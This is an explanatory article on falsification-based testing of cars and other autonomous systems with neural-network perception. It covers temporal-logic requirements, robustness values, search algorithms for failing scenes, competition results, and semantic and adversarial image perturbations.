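# Falsification and counterexample-guided retraining of autonomous systems with learned perception

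## What does it mean to falsify a system that steers by a neural network?

Falsification is a way of testing a control system in simulation. An engineer writes down a precise requirement, such as a minimum distance to other cars, and a program runs simulations under varying conditions, searching for a run that violates the requirement. The method was developed in control engineering, on models of gearboxes, engines and heating systems. Since 2017 researchers have extended it to cars, aircraft and robots with learned perception, in which a neural network turns data from a camera or a lidar (a laser range scanner) into estimates that the controller acts on. Engineers can also use the failures to retrain the network, by adding the images it got wrong to its training data.

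### A car that brakes for obstacles

The standard example is an automatic emergency braking system, which Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) use as their test case in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. A camera on the front of the car takes a picture, and a neural network classifies it as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". In some designs the network also outputs a distance. The controller combines this output with the car's speed and sets the brakes. The car slows down or keeps going, and the camera takes its next picture from the car's new position. Seshia, Desai and colleagues explain in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that this last step closes the loop, because the car's movement generates new images that go back into the network. The network is the perception component, and the closed-loop system is the network, controller,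 vehicle and environment together.

Because of the loop, the number of mistakes a network makes is a poor guide to the harm they do. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a camera that takes 20 pictures a second moves one metre between pictures. If the network misses an obstacle in a single picture, the car brakes one metre later, and if it misses the obstacle in forty pictures in a row, the car brakes 40 metres later. Forty single misses scattered over an hour's drive would add the same amount to the error rate but might never matter. Some mistakes have no effect. In one braking system that Dreossi and colleagues tested, the controller relied on the camera only for obstacles more than 30 m away, so a wrong classification at about 5 m changed nothing. This is the reason for distinguishing component-level counterexamples, where only the network's output is wrong, from system-level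 counterexamples, where the car as a whole breaks its requirement.

### Where to put the requirement

To test a system against a requirement, somebody has to write the requirement down. This is easy for a sorting program, whose output must contain the same items as its input, in ascending order. Nobody knows how to do it for "detects cars correctly". A complete specification would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a car, and it would have to cover a car half hidden behind a van, a car on a trailer, a reflection in a shop window and a photograph of a car on a billboard. Anyone who had such a definition could program it directly and would not need a network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, raise the problem for a module that has to tell humans from other objects, and they suspect that a formal specification is impossible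 for some perceptual tasks. The usual substitute is a collection of labelled images, which specifies the right answer only for those images.

Seshia, Desai et al. survey several partial specifications, including robustness (two nearly identical images should get the same answer) and invariance (shifting or enlarging a car in the picture should not change the answer). Engineers can write both as formulas and check them. But a network that outputs "no car" for every picture satisfies both, so properties like these do not establish that a network detects cars correctly.

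The requirement "the distance to any obstacle never falls below 5 m" refers only to positions, which a simulator tracks exactly, and not to pixels or the network. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose specifying the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system and leaving the perception component without an exact specification. Most falsification work on learned perception follows this advice.

Placing the requirement on the whole car makes the specification problem much smaller but doesn't remove it. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, the distance requirement for the braking car applies only while the car is moving. Without that condition, a parked car would fail whenever a pedestrian walked up to it. The 5 m threshold is also a choice, and a bad one for a queue at a traffic light. A car that never moves meets the requirement, so an engineer who cares about more than collisions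 has to add others, such as that the car reaches its destination. A requirement on the whole car also doesn't identify which part caused a failure. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the system-level requirement, but they describe these as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

### Always, and eventually within ten seconds

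Requirements of this kind are about how things unfold over time, and engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation that adds words for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The version most common in this field is signal temporal logic, which handles quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. Two of its operators carry most of the weight. "Always" has the symbol $\mathbf{G}$ (for "globally"), so that

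$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{distance} \ge 5)$$

means that at every moment of the run the distance is at least 5 m. "Eventually" has the symbol $\mathbf{F}$ (for "future") and usually comes with a time window: $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,(\text{speed} = 0)$ means that at some moment within the next 10 seconds the car stands still. The operators nest. "Whenever an obstacle appears, the car comes to a stop within 10 seconds" becomes

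$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{obstacle} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,(\text{speed} = 0)\big).$$

A third operator, "until", is more basic than either, and logicians define the other two from it.

A simulation run produces a trace, the record of the states of the car and its environment at each time step. In the classical form of the logic, a formula is either true or false of a trace. A run in which the car stays 20 m clear of everything and a run in which it comes within a centimetre of the limit both count as "true", so a search program that receives only these verdicts can't tell that the second run is the better one to search near. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) explains that true-or-false verdicts therefore don't suit falsifiers, which typically rely on hill-climbing, the improvement of a solution in small steps.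 The remedy, which the paper credits to Fainekos and Pappas in 2006, is to replace the verdict with a number.

### The robustness value

The number is the robustness value, written $\rho$. It is positive if the trace satisfies the requirement and negative if the trace violates it, and its size measures the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which build the value of a long formula out of the values of its parts:

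| Formula | In words | Robustness value at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h \ge 0$ | a measured quantity $h$ is at least zero | $h(t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi, t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | $\min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | always $\varphi$, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | $\inf$ of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over $t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]$ |
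| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | eventually $\varphi$, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | $\sup$ of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over $t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]$ |

When the trace has finitely many time steps, the infimum ($\inf$) and supremum ($\sup$) are the smallest and largest values. "Always" takes the smallest because it is violated if the condition fails at even one time step, while "eventually" takes the largest because the condition only has to hold once.

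Suppose the requirement is that the distance is always at least 5 m, and a run gives distances of 20, 12, 7, 6 and 9 m at five successive moments. To write the requirement as $h \ge 0$, we let $h$ be the distance minus 5, which gives values of 15, 7, 2, 1 and 4. The robustness value of the run is the smallest of these, +1, so the car met the requirement with 1 m to spare. If the fourth distance were 4 m instead of 6 m, the robustness value would be −1 and the run would be a counterexample.

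Suppose a second requirement says that the car must eventually slow to 3 m/s or less, and that its speeds in both runs are 15, 11, 6, 2 and 0 m/s. Here $h$ is 3 minus the speed, which gives −12, −8, −3, 1 and 3, and "eventually" takes the largest value, +3. The rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two requirements' results, which is +1 in the first run and −1 in the second. This rule compares metres with metres per second. If the speed were in kilometres per hour, the +3 would be +10.8. Changing units never changes the sign, but it can change which part of a combined requirement sets the value, and therefore which part the search works on.

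The rules also cover the condition that the car is moving. "If $p$ then $q$" is shorthand for "not both $p$ and not-$q$", so by the rules for negation and "and", its score is the larger of $-\rho(p)$ and $\rho(q)$. If "moving" means a speed of at least 0.5 m/s, a car that has stopped 3 m from a wall scores the larger of +0.5 and −2, which is +0.5, a pass. A car that drives past the wall at 4 m/s at the same distance scores the larger of −3.5 and −2, which is −2, a violation by 2.

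A score of 0 is ambiguous. A braking car that comes to exactly 5 m satisfies "at least 5 m" and violates "more than 5 m", yet both formulas score 0. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) therefore links the score to the verdict only for values strictly above or strictly below zero. The definition in the 2017 paper by Dreossi and colleagues also scores a predicate of the form $p < 0$ as $p$, which has the wrong sign, but the results in that paper follow the usual convention, with collisions negative.

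### Falsification as minimisation

With the number in hand, the definition is short. Let $e$ stand for a scene, meaning everything the tester may vary: starting positions, speeds, the colour of the other car, the time of day. Let $M(e)$ be the trace that the simulator produces from that scene, and $\varphi$ the requirement. Falsification is the attempt to solve

$$\min_{e}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\, M(e),\, 0\big)$$

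where the 0 marks the start of the run. Any scene with a negative value is a counterexample. The program does not have to reach the true minimum and can stop at the first negative number. In his lecture slides Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, sums the idea up as "Verification as Optimization". In ordinary testing somebody supplies the inputs and checks the results. A falsifier, as *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) draws the contrast, searches for the input itself, one attempt after another.

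A benchmark from control engineering, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use as their running example, illustrates this. The system is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, and the requirement is that its speed stays at or below 120 during the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at about 119.6 within the first 20 seconds and passes 120 shortly after them, so the robustness value is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 within the window and the value is −0.21. A true-or-false check would give the first run the same result as a run in which the car never moved, whereas the value of +0.42 shows that similar inputs are worth searching. Real problems are usually harder, because the nested minima and maxima make the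 value jump or change slope suddenly as the scene changes, so most search algorithms don't use derivatives.

Falsification can show that a system violates a requirement, but it cannot prove that the system always meets it. Formal verification takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a requirement, and aims to return either "yes", ideally with a proof, or "no", with a counterexample. A falsifier can only return the "no". A failing run settles the matter for the simulated system, and anyone with the simulator can inspect it, though the real car might not fail in the same scene. If ten thousand runs all satisfy the requirement, the next one may still violate it, because the falsifier may never have tried the scene that causes a failure. Researchers accept this limitation because a proof is often out of reach. Dreossi and colleagues hold that one cannot expect a proof of correctness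 for the systems they study, which have strongly non-linear dynamics and parts whose inner workings are unknown. Methods that do aim at proof compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the modelled system can do, but they have other drawbacks.

### From heating systems to cameras

The first falsifiers did not involve neural networks. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presented a toolbox for Simulink, the modelling program in which much of the car and aircraft industry designs its control software. A sampler proposes an input, Simulink runs the simulation, and an analyser computes the robustness value of the trace, which the sampler uses to choose the next input before the process repeats. If time runs out before the toolbox finds a violation, it returns the trace with the lowest value so far, from which the developer may learn why the requirement holds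 or where to look next.

The demonstration problem was a building with ten rooms and four heaters, in which each room had its own minimum temperature, between 13 and 14.5 degrees. The search covered the ten starting temperatures, each between 17 and 18 degrees, and four numbers describing an input signal. S-TaLiRo found a run that violated the requirement, with a robustness value of −0.429. This was one success on one model, but *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) compares a search guided by robustness with uniform random sampling on complex models and reports that the guided search found violations more consistently.

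The other early tool was Breach, which Alexandre Donzé published in 2010. According to Annapureddy and colleagues, it was the only other public toolbox that could compute robustness values for real-valued signals, but it could not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models. By 2017 it could serve as the falsifier in the braking car work, which Donzé wrote with two coauthors.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia combined two lines of research that had been separate. Control engineers had falsified closed loops that contained no learned parts. Machine-learning researchers had looked for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, but they studied the network by itself. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia claimed that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first method for falsifying temporal-logic requirements of closed-loop systems with machine-learning components. They name DeepXplore, a testing tool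 for neural networks, as the closest earlier work in spirit. DeepXplore examines the learning software in detail and measures how much of the network its tests exercise, whereas their method checks whether the car hits something.

The step was hard because images contain so many more values to search. In the heating problem the search covered fourteen numbers. A single colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million, and a drive consists of thousands of pictures. Nearly all combinations of those numbers produce images that look nothing like a road. The 2017 work avoided this problem by searching over a few meaningful properties of the scene, such as the position of the car ahead and the brightness of the picture. Two years later, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) built the same idea into a general toolkit, VerifAI. They described falsification for control systems as already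 well studied, with several tools available, and credited themselves "and others" with extending it to learned components.

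## How does the search choose which scene to simulate next?

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that one run in a realistic driving simulator can take a minute or more, so a falsifier running overnight can test only a few hundred scenes. The algorithm that picks the scenes is called the sampler. Passive samplers ignore the results of earlier runs, while active samplers use them, usually as robustness values.

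### Random draws and the Halton sequence

Uniform random sampling gives every value in a feature's range the same chance in every run. It assumes nothing about how the robustness value depends on the scene. If a fraction $p$ of all scenes fail, the chance that $n$ runs include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The chance that 1,500 randomly sampled scenes include at least one failure is almost 100% if one scene in a hundred fails, 78% if one in a thousand fails, and 14% if one in ten thousand fails. Random sampling is therefore poor at finding rare failures. It doesn't use earlier results to choose the next scene, so a run that came within a centimetre of failure doesn't improve its chances.

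Chance also puts some random scenes almost on top of each other and leaves gaps elsewhere. The Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that spreads out more evenly. To get a feature's value for run $k$, write $k$ in some base and mirror its digits behind the point. In base 2 the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. In base 3 they are 1, 2, 10 and 11, which become 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and 4/9. A search over two features uses one base for each, so its first four scenes are

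$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13\right),\ \left(\tfrac14,\tfrac23\right),\ \left(\tfrac34,\tfrac19\right),\ \left(\tfrac18,\tfrac49\right),$$

where 0 and 1 stand for the two ends of each feature's range.

Discrepancy is a measure of how unevenly a set of points fills the space. For every box $B$ with one corner at the origin, we compare the fraction of the points that lie inside with the box's area, and take the largest difference:

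$$D = \sup_{B}\left|\frac{\text{points in } B}{n} - \text{area}(B)\right|.$$

For the four points above, the worst box extends to 3/4 in the first direction and 2/3 in the second. Its area is 1/2 and it contains all four points, so the discrepancy is 1/2. As more points are added, the discrepancy of a two-dimensional Halton sequence shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)^2/n$, up to a constant, while the discrepancy of random points shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

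The advantage fades with many features, because each feature needs its own prime number as a base. The seventh and eighth features use 17 and 19, so their first 16 values are 1/17, 2/17, 3/17 and so on for the seventh, and 1/19, 2/19, 3/19 and so on for the eighth. The two features rise together along a straight line, and none of those 16 runs combines a high value of one with a low value of the other. The sequence works well with few features. In the 2019 paper on VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues report that they found it effective for falsification, and they recommend passive samplers to users who want a diverse set of counterexamples.

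### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps one current scene and repeatedly tries a neighbour of it, for example with the pedestrian half a metre further left. If the neighbour has a lower robustness value, it becomes the current scene. If its value is higher by $\Delta$, it still becomes the current scene with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that the program lowers as the search goes on. A step that raises the value by 1 has a 61% chance of acceptance at $T=2$ and a chance below 1% at $T=0.2$. The search can therefore escape a shallow local minimum early on, but later it moves almost only to scenes with lower values. It relies on neighbouring scenes having similar values, and if the temperature drops too fast, it stays near whichever local minimum it has reached.

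Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing among VerifAI's passive samplers, which they define as using no feedback from the simulation, but the toolkit's documentation page *Search Techniques* lists it as active. Active is the normal classification, because annealing needs a neighbour's robustness value to decide whether to accept it. PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of the S-TaLiRo toolbox, offers both a form of annealing and uniform sampling, and its documentation describes only the uniform sampler as ignoring the values of earlier samples.

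### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, simulates them, keeps the fraction with the lowest robustness values, fits a new distribution to those, and repeats.

Suppose a parked van can hide a pedestrian from the camera, and the search varies only the van's position along the road. The starting distribution is a bell curve with mean 30 m and standard deviation 10 m, and a batch of ten runs gives these results:

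| Van position (m) | 14 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 37 | 42 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 11.0 |

None of the runs is a counterexample. The three lowest values came from the runs at 19, 23 and 27 m. The new bell curve takes its mean, 23 m, and its standard deviation, 3.3 m, from these three runs. About two thirds of the next batch will fall between 20 and 26 m, where only one of the first ten draws fell.

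When there are several features, the simplest version fits each one separately, so it can miss which combinations cause failures. For example, a detector might miss dark cars at dusk and white cars in bright sun but handle the other two combinations. The refitted distribution would make both colours and both kinds of light more likely, so half of its draws would still be harmless. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into equal intervals, or buckets, and Viswanadha and colleagues suggest analysing how the features vary together in future work. The method can also narrow its search too early. If the first batch includes three scenes from one dangerous region and none from another, the second region may never be sampled.

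### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation does more computation between runs to get more information from each one. It fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the robustness value of scenes not yet simulated. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each scene a predicted value and a standard deviation that is small near scenes already simulated and large far from them. An acquisition function combines these two numbers into a score. The search then simulates the scene with the best score and updates the surrogate with the result.

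The choice of acquisition function can change which scene is simulated next. Suppose the lowest value so far is 0.7 and there are two candidate scenes. The first is close to an earlier run, and the surrogate predicts 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second is in an unexplored region, and the surrogate predicts 2.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Probability of improvement, a common rule, selects the scene most likely to beat 0.7, which is the first (69% against 26%). But a falsifier needs a value below zero, and the chance of that is about 0.1% for the first scene and 16% for the second. Setting the target at 0 instead of 0.7 would select the second scene, as would choosing the scene with the lowest prediction minus two standard deviations (0.2 for the first and −2.0 for the second). Thompson sampling draws one random value for each scene from the surrogate's prediction and selects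 the scene with the lowest draw, so it would select the second about one time in four.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) compares Thompson sampling with probability of improvement on a simulated driving function. It describes probability of improvement as greedy and warns that the optimisation can get stuck in a local minimum, a scene that is worse than all its neighbours but not the worst overall. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process exactly also grows with the cube of the number of runs, and the method relies on the robustness value changing fairly smoothly.

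### Choosing disturbances while the simulation runs

All these samplers fix a list of numbers before the run begins. This is awkward when the danger comes from a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian who hesitates, steps back and then crosses. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent can choose the pedestrian's next move at every time step.

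Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision avoidance systems, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most probable failure. The tester supplies a probability distribution for disturbances such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. At each step, the agent chooses a disturbance $x_t$ and receives the reward $\log p(x_t)$, which is lower for less probable disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the agent gets a large penalty that grows with the remaining distance from failure. If the disturbances are independent, the log probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable failure. For example, with normally distributed gusts, five gusts of one standard deviation each are about 22,000 times as probable as one gust of five standard deviations and four steps of calm. If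 both sequences cause a failure, the agent should choose the five moderate gusts.

The answer is only as good as the distribution the tester supplied, and an agent may need many runs before it learns anything, because most early runs end in the same penalty. A related approach avoids repeating the beginning of a promising run by growing a tree. It stores the simulator's state partway through the run and tries several continuations from there. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) compares how much computation such trees and other methods need. On its scale, uniform sampling needed 11,564, Bayesian optimisation 7,901, and a tree that grew at random, with no knowledge of the system, 7,192. The best tree needed 4,524, but it also used an estimate of the distance to failure.

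### Several requirements at once

A car has to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and obey traffic lights. If the engineer joins these requirements with "and", the search works on whichever requirement currently has the lowest value and stops at the first violation. An engineer who wants to know whether the car can break several requirements in the same run needs a different approach.

Viswanadha and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between trying them all and playing the best one. In their sampler the machines are buckets. For each feature, the program computes a score for every bucket $j$,

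$$Q_j = \hat\mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},$$

where $\hat\mu_j$ is the share of runs in that bucket that produced counterexamples, $T_j$ is the number of those runs and $t$ is the number of runs overall. It takes the bucket with the highest score, breaks ties at random, and draws a value uniformly inside it.

Suppose a feature has two buckets, and after 100 runs the first has produced 27 counterexamples in 90 runs and the second none in 10. Their scores are 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 and 0 + 0.96 = 0.96, so the search samples the second bucket next. After another 15 runs there without a counterexample, the second bucket's score is 0.616, just under the first's 0.625, and the search returns to the first.

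When there are several requirements, the user also supplies a rulebook, a diagram showing which requirements matter more than others. One run outranks another if, for every requirement on which the other run has the lower robustness value, the first has the lower value on some more important requirement. If neither run outranks the other, the sampler keeps both. When a run violates a combination of requirements that outranks an earlier combination, the program discards the earlier combination and the credit its buckets had earned, so the search moves towards progressively worse failures.

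Viswanadha and colleagues tested the method at a simulated crossroads, where the car under test and five other cars drove towards the junction and then went straight on or turned. The car under test had to stay at least 5 m from each of the others, which gave five requirements. When these were ranked by priority, the bandit sampler found violations of four requirements running one simulation at a time and of all five running five in parallel. Without a ranking, it found violations of three and four, respectively. The cross-entropy sampler, whose single objective counted only a violation of all five requirements as a failure, found no failures. That objective does not reward violating only four requirements, so much of the bandit sampler's advantage probably comes from building on partial successes.

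### Why active search stalls

Much of what researchers know about stalled searches comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. In its falsification category, participants run their own tools on shared benchmarks, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. An organiser checks many of the submitted inputs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, with uniform random sampling as a baseline. The benchmarks include a gearbox, a fuel controller and a line of five cars. A few have neural-network controllers, but none has a camera.

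A search can have trouble when the robustness value stays flat and then jumps. If a network detects a pedestrian at every brightness above 0.2 and misses him below that, the car may stop with 3 m to spare in every bright scene and hit him in every dark one. A search that starts in daylight then gets the value 3 everywhere, with no indication of which direction leads to the failure. Part-X, one of the methods in the competition, divides the space into smaller and smaller regions and fits a separate surrogate in each, so it assumes only that the value is locally continuous. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool, rewards the agent during the run for behaviour that contributes to a violation, which gives it more to learn from than one number at the end. On the requirement that the gearbox car stays below 120 for 20 seconds, random sampling found no violation in any of ten trials, while Part-X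 and CRLFal each found one in all ten, after about 31 runs on average.

Differences in scale can also hide useful information from the search. One gearbox requirement says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the road speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A run's robustness value is the larger of two numbers: the highest engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the highest road speed. A run that reaches 4,000 revolutions per minute scores at least 1,000, whether the car reached a speed of 10 or 60, so road speed doesn't affect the score until the search has brought the engine speed down. ForeSee avoids comparing the two by using a tree search to choose which part of the formula to work on and then optimising that part alone. On a variant with a speed limit of 50 over 8 seconds, it needed 252 runs on average, against 472 for random sampling,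 but on the conjunction of three such requirements it needed slightly more than random sampling, 163 against 149.

The number of features is a problem for every method. Twenty features with two settings each allow more than a million combinations, and a surrogate needs many runs before its predictions are useful. Part-X tries to identify features that it need not divide further. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours to simulate, searches a fast approximation of the model, checks each failure on the original, and corrects the approximation when the failure is spurious. How the engineer describes the inputs can matter more than the algorithm. For the requirement that the gearbox stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, random sampling found a violation in one trial out of ten when the tools could choose their own form of input signal, and in all ten, after about 20 runs,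 when the rules prescribed inputs that change in steps.

After a search finds a failure, it can keep finding the same one. Dang (2018) explains that common black-box methods bias their sampling towards a local optimum, and proposes guiding exploration by how much of the space the search has covered. Viswanadha and colleagues measured the trade-off between the number and variety of counterexamples on seven traffic scenarios, simulating each for 30 minutes. Their bandit sampler found slightly fewer but more varied counterexamples than cross-entropy sampling, and more counterexamples than Halton sampling.

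### Does active search beat random sampling?

On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks with prescribed input signals, random sampling does surprisingly well. Khandait and colleagues report its results on 22 requirements. It found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of them, in six to eight trials for another three, and in none for the other four. The table shows some of the results as the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of runs in those trials in brackets. ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation, searches for violations of all of a benchmark's requirements together, and it shared its 1,500 runs among them.

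| Requirement | Random | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| Low revs imply speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
| Last two of five cars at most 40 apart | 10 (16) | 10 (18) | 10 (39) | 10 (5) | 10 (2) |

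The competition names no winner, and the table gives little reason to name one. Active search helps most on hard requirements, and on easy ones some active tools are slower than random sampling. Some requirements are still too hard for every tool. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced five synthetic benchmarks, including one that no tool could falsify. The 2026 results don't include a success on it either.

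GLLMPro, which first took part in 2026, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the original names of the signals and the results so far. For the requirement in the first row of the table, it succeeded on its first run in every trial. It had no earlier results to learn from, so the success came from the model's prior knowledge. Full throttle throughout breaks that requirement, which is easy to guess from knowing what a throttle does, but a uniform sampler almost never draws the maximum several times in a row. Prior knowledge may help less against a camera network, because its mistakes are harder to guess from the names of the scene's features.

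For systems with learned perception, the most careful comparison began as a replication. In 2023 Haq and colleagues presented MORLOT, which uses reinforcement learning to steer the car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather, and reported that it found more violations than random sampling. The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran the experiment with six requirements on three routes, 20 times per method and route, with four hours for each attempt. In the original code they found a setting that changed how the program detected collisions. With the default setting, the random baseline had to rely on computed distances, which often stayed just above zero in real collisions, while MORLOT's code counted such collisions properly.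 Once random sampling could use the simulator's collision sensors too, the difference vanished:

| Average violations per attempt | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random, with collision sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random, distances only | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

Giamattei and colleagues then investigated why the agent had learned so little. MORLOT pursued six objectives whose rewards could conflict, and its table-based learning algorithm had to divide continuous quantities such as speed into steps. They replaced it with an agent that had one objective and used a neural network instead of a table, and the new agent significantly outperformed random sampling. Reinforcement learning can therefore help test such systems, but the result depends on how the tester sets up the problem. A small difference in how the code counts collisions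 was enough to create an apparent advantage of three to five times.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, report a gain over random sampling on a wider range of systems. They pair each target system with a stand-in that takes fewer resources to test. For a test on real street images from the KITTI dataset, the stand-in is a synthetic copy of the same streets. In each round, the method selects scenes unlike those it has already tested, uses the stand-in runs and earlier target results to predict which will fail, groups the likely failures into clusters and tests one scene from each cluster on the target system. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, it found at best twice as many failures as random sampling and other active methods with the same number of target tests. The comparison with random sampling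 does not isolate the benefit of choosing scenes actively, because the method also used results from the stand-in runs, as many as 2,000 on the four-legged robot, and random sampling did not.

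## How can one search when the input is an image?

All these samplers need a short list of numbers to vary, and the list of pixel values in a camera picture is far too long. Each of the 1.8 million values in a 1000 by 600 colour picture has 256 levels, so Dreossi and colleagues put the number of possible pictures at

$$256^{1000 \times 600 \times 3} = 256^{1{,}800{,}000},$$

which has about 4.3 million digits. Sampling from this set would be useless even if it were fast, because a network that finds no car in a picture of random static hasn't made a mistake.

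### Searching over scenes

One can search over descriptions of scenes and use a program to draw the picture for each description. The set of these descriptions is the semantic feature space. In the first braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the features are the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture. Each runs from 0 to 1, so a scene is a point $a = (a_1, a_2, a_3)$ in a cube, and a function $\gamma$ turns the point into a picture of a desert road. The picture $\gamma(0,0,0)$ is dark and shows a car close by on the left, while $\gamma(1,1,1)$ is bright and shows a car far away on the right. A grid of a thousand points covers this cube with steps of about 0.1 in each direction.

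A scene also has to set up the simulation. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes this with two functions of the same scene, a renderer that produces the picture and a model of the closed loop that produces the system's behaviour. The two have to match, so if the picture shows a car at 40 m, the simulated car must also be 40 m away. In the braking study the user set up this link by hand, with 0.2 on the distance axis standing for 40 m. A driving simulator provides it automatically because it draws its pictures from the same positions that it uses for the physics. The scene also provides the correct label, so nobody has to look at the picture to establish that "no car" is wrong when the program put a car there.

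A search over chosen features can find only failures that those features can express. If the features do not include rain, the search will not reveal that a network misses cars in the rain. Adding rain as a feature would help, but every added feature makes the space harder to search.

The pictures in the 2017 study showed a single car on one fixed background. Later work uses generative models, networks that learn from examples to produce new images. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses Fader Networks, a type of generative model with adjustable attributes, and searches the attribute settings for an image that a classifier gets wrong. This method doesn't require building a three-dimensional scene, and there are far fewer settings to search than pixels. For driving, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) lists three learned ways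 of producing camera input: image translation, which changes the style of a picture; diffusion models, which build a picture out of noise step by step; and neural rendering, which produces new views of a reconstructed real street.

These methods change what the tester can vary. In a reconstructed street, for example, the tester might vary the positions of the camera and the cars. The methods can also make the label less certain. A conventional simulator draws a car where the scene description places it, but a diffusion model prompted with "car at 40 m" may draw the car at 30 m or leave it out. The network's output of "no car" could then be correct, so the tester has to check the image before counting it as a counterexample.

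### Adversarial noise and adversarial scenes

Most research on fooling neural networks works directly on the pixels. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, state the usual problem as follows. Given a picture $x$ and a classifier $F$, find the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a label in a chosen set $T$ of wrong labels:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mu(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \in T,$$

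where $\mu$ measures the size of the change. A simple method is the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the network's error depends on each pixel value and moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_F(x)\big).$$

A toy classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of the 1.8 million pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and answers "car" if the total is positive. Changing every value by one brightness level out of 255, always in the direction that lowers the total, reduces it by about 7. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only 0.005. Ordinary camera noise would therefore almost never cause such a large drop, but an attacker can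 cause one with access to the network or to a substitute trained to imitate it.

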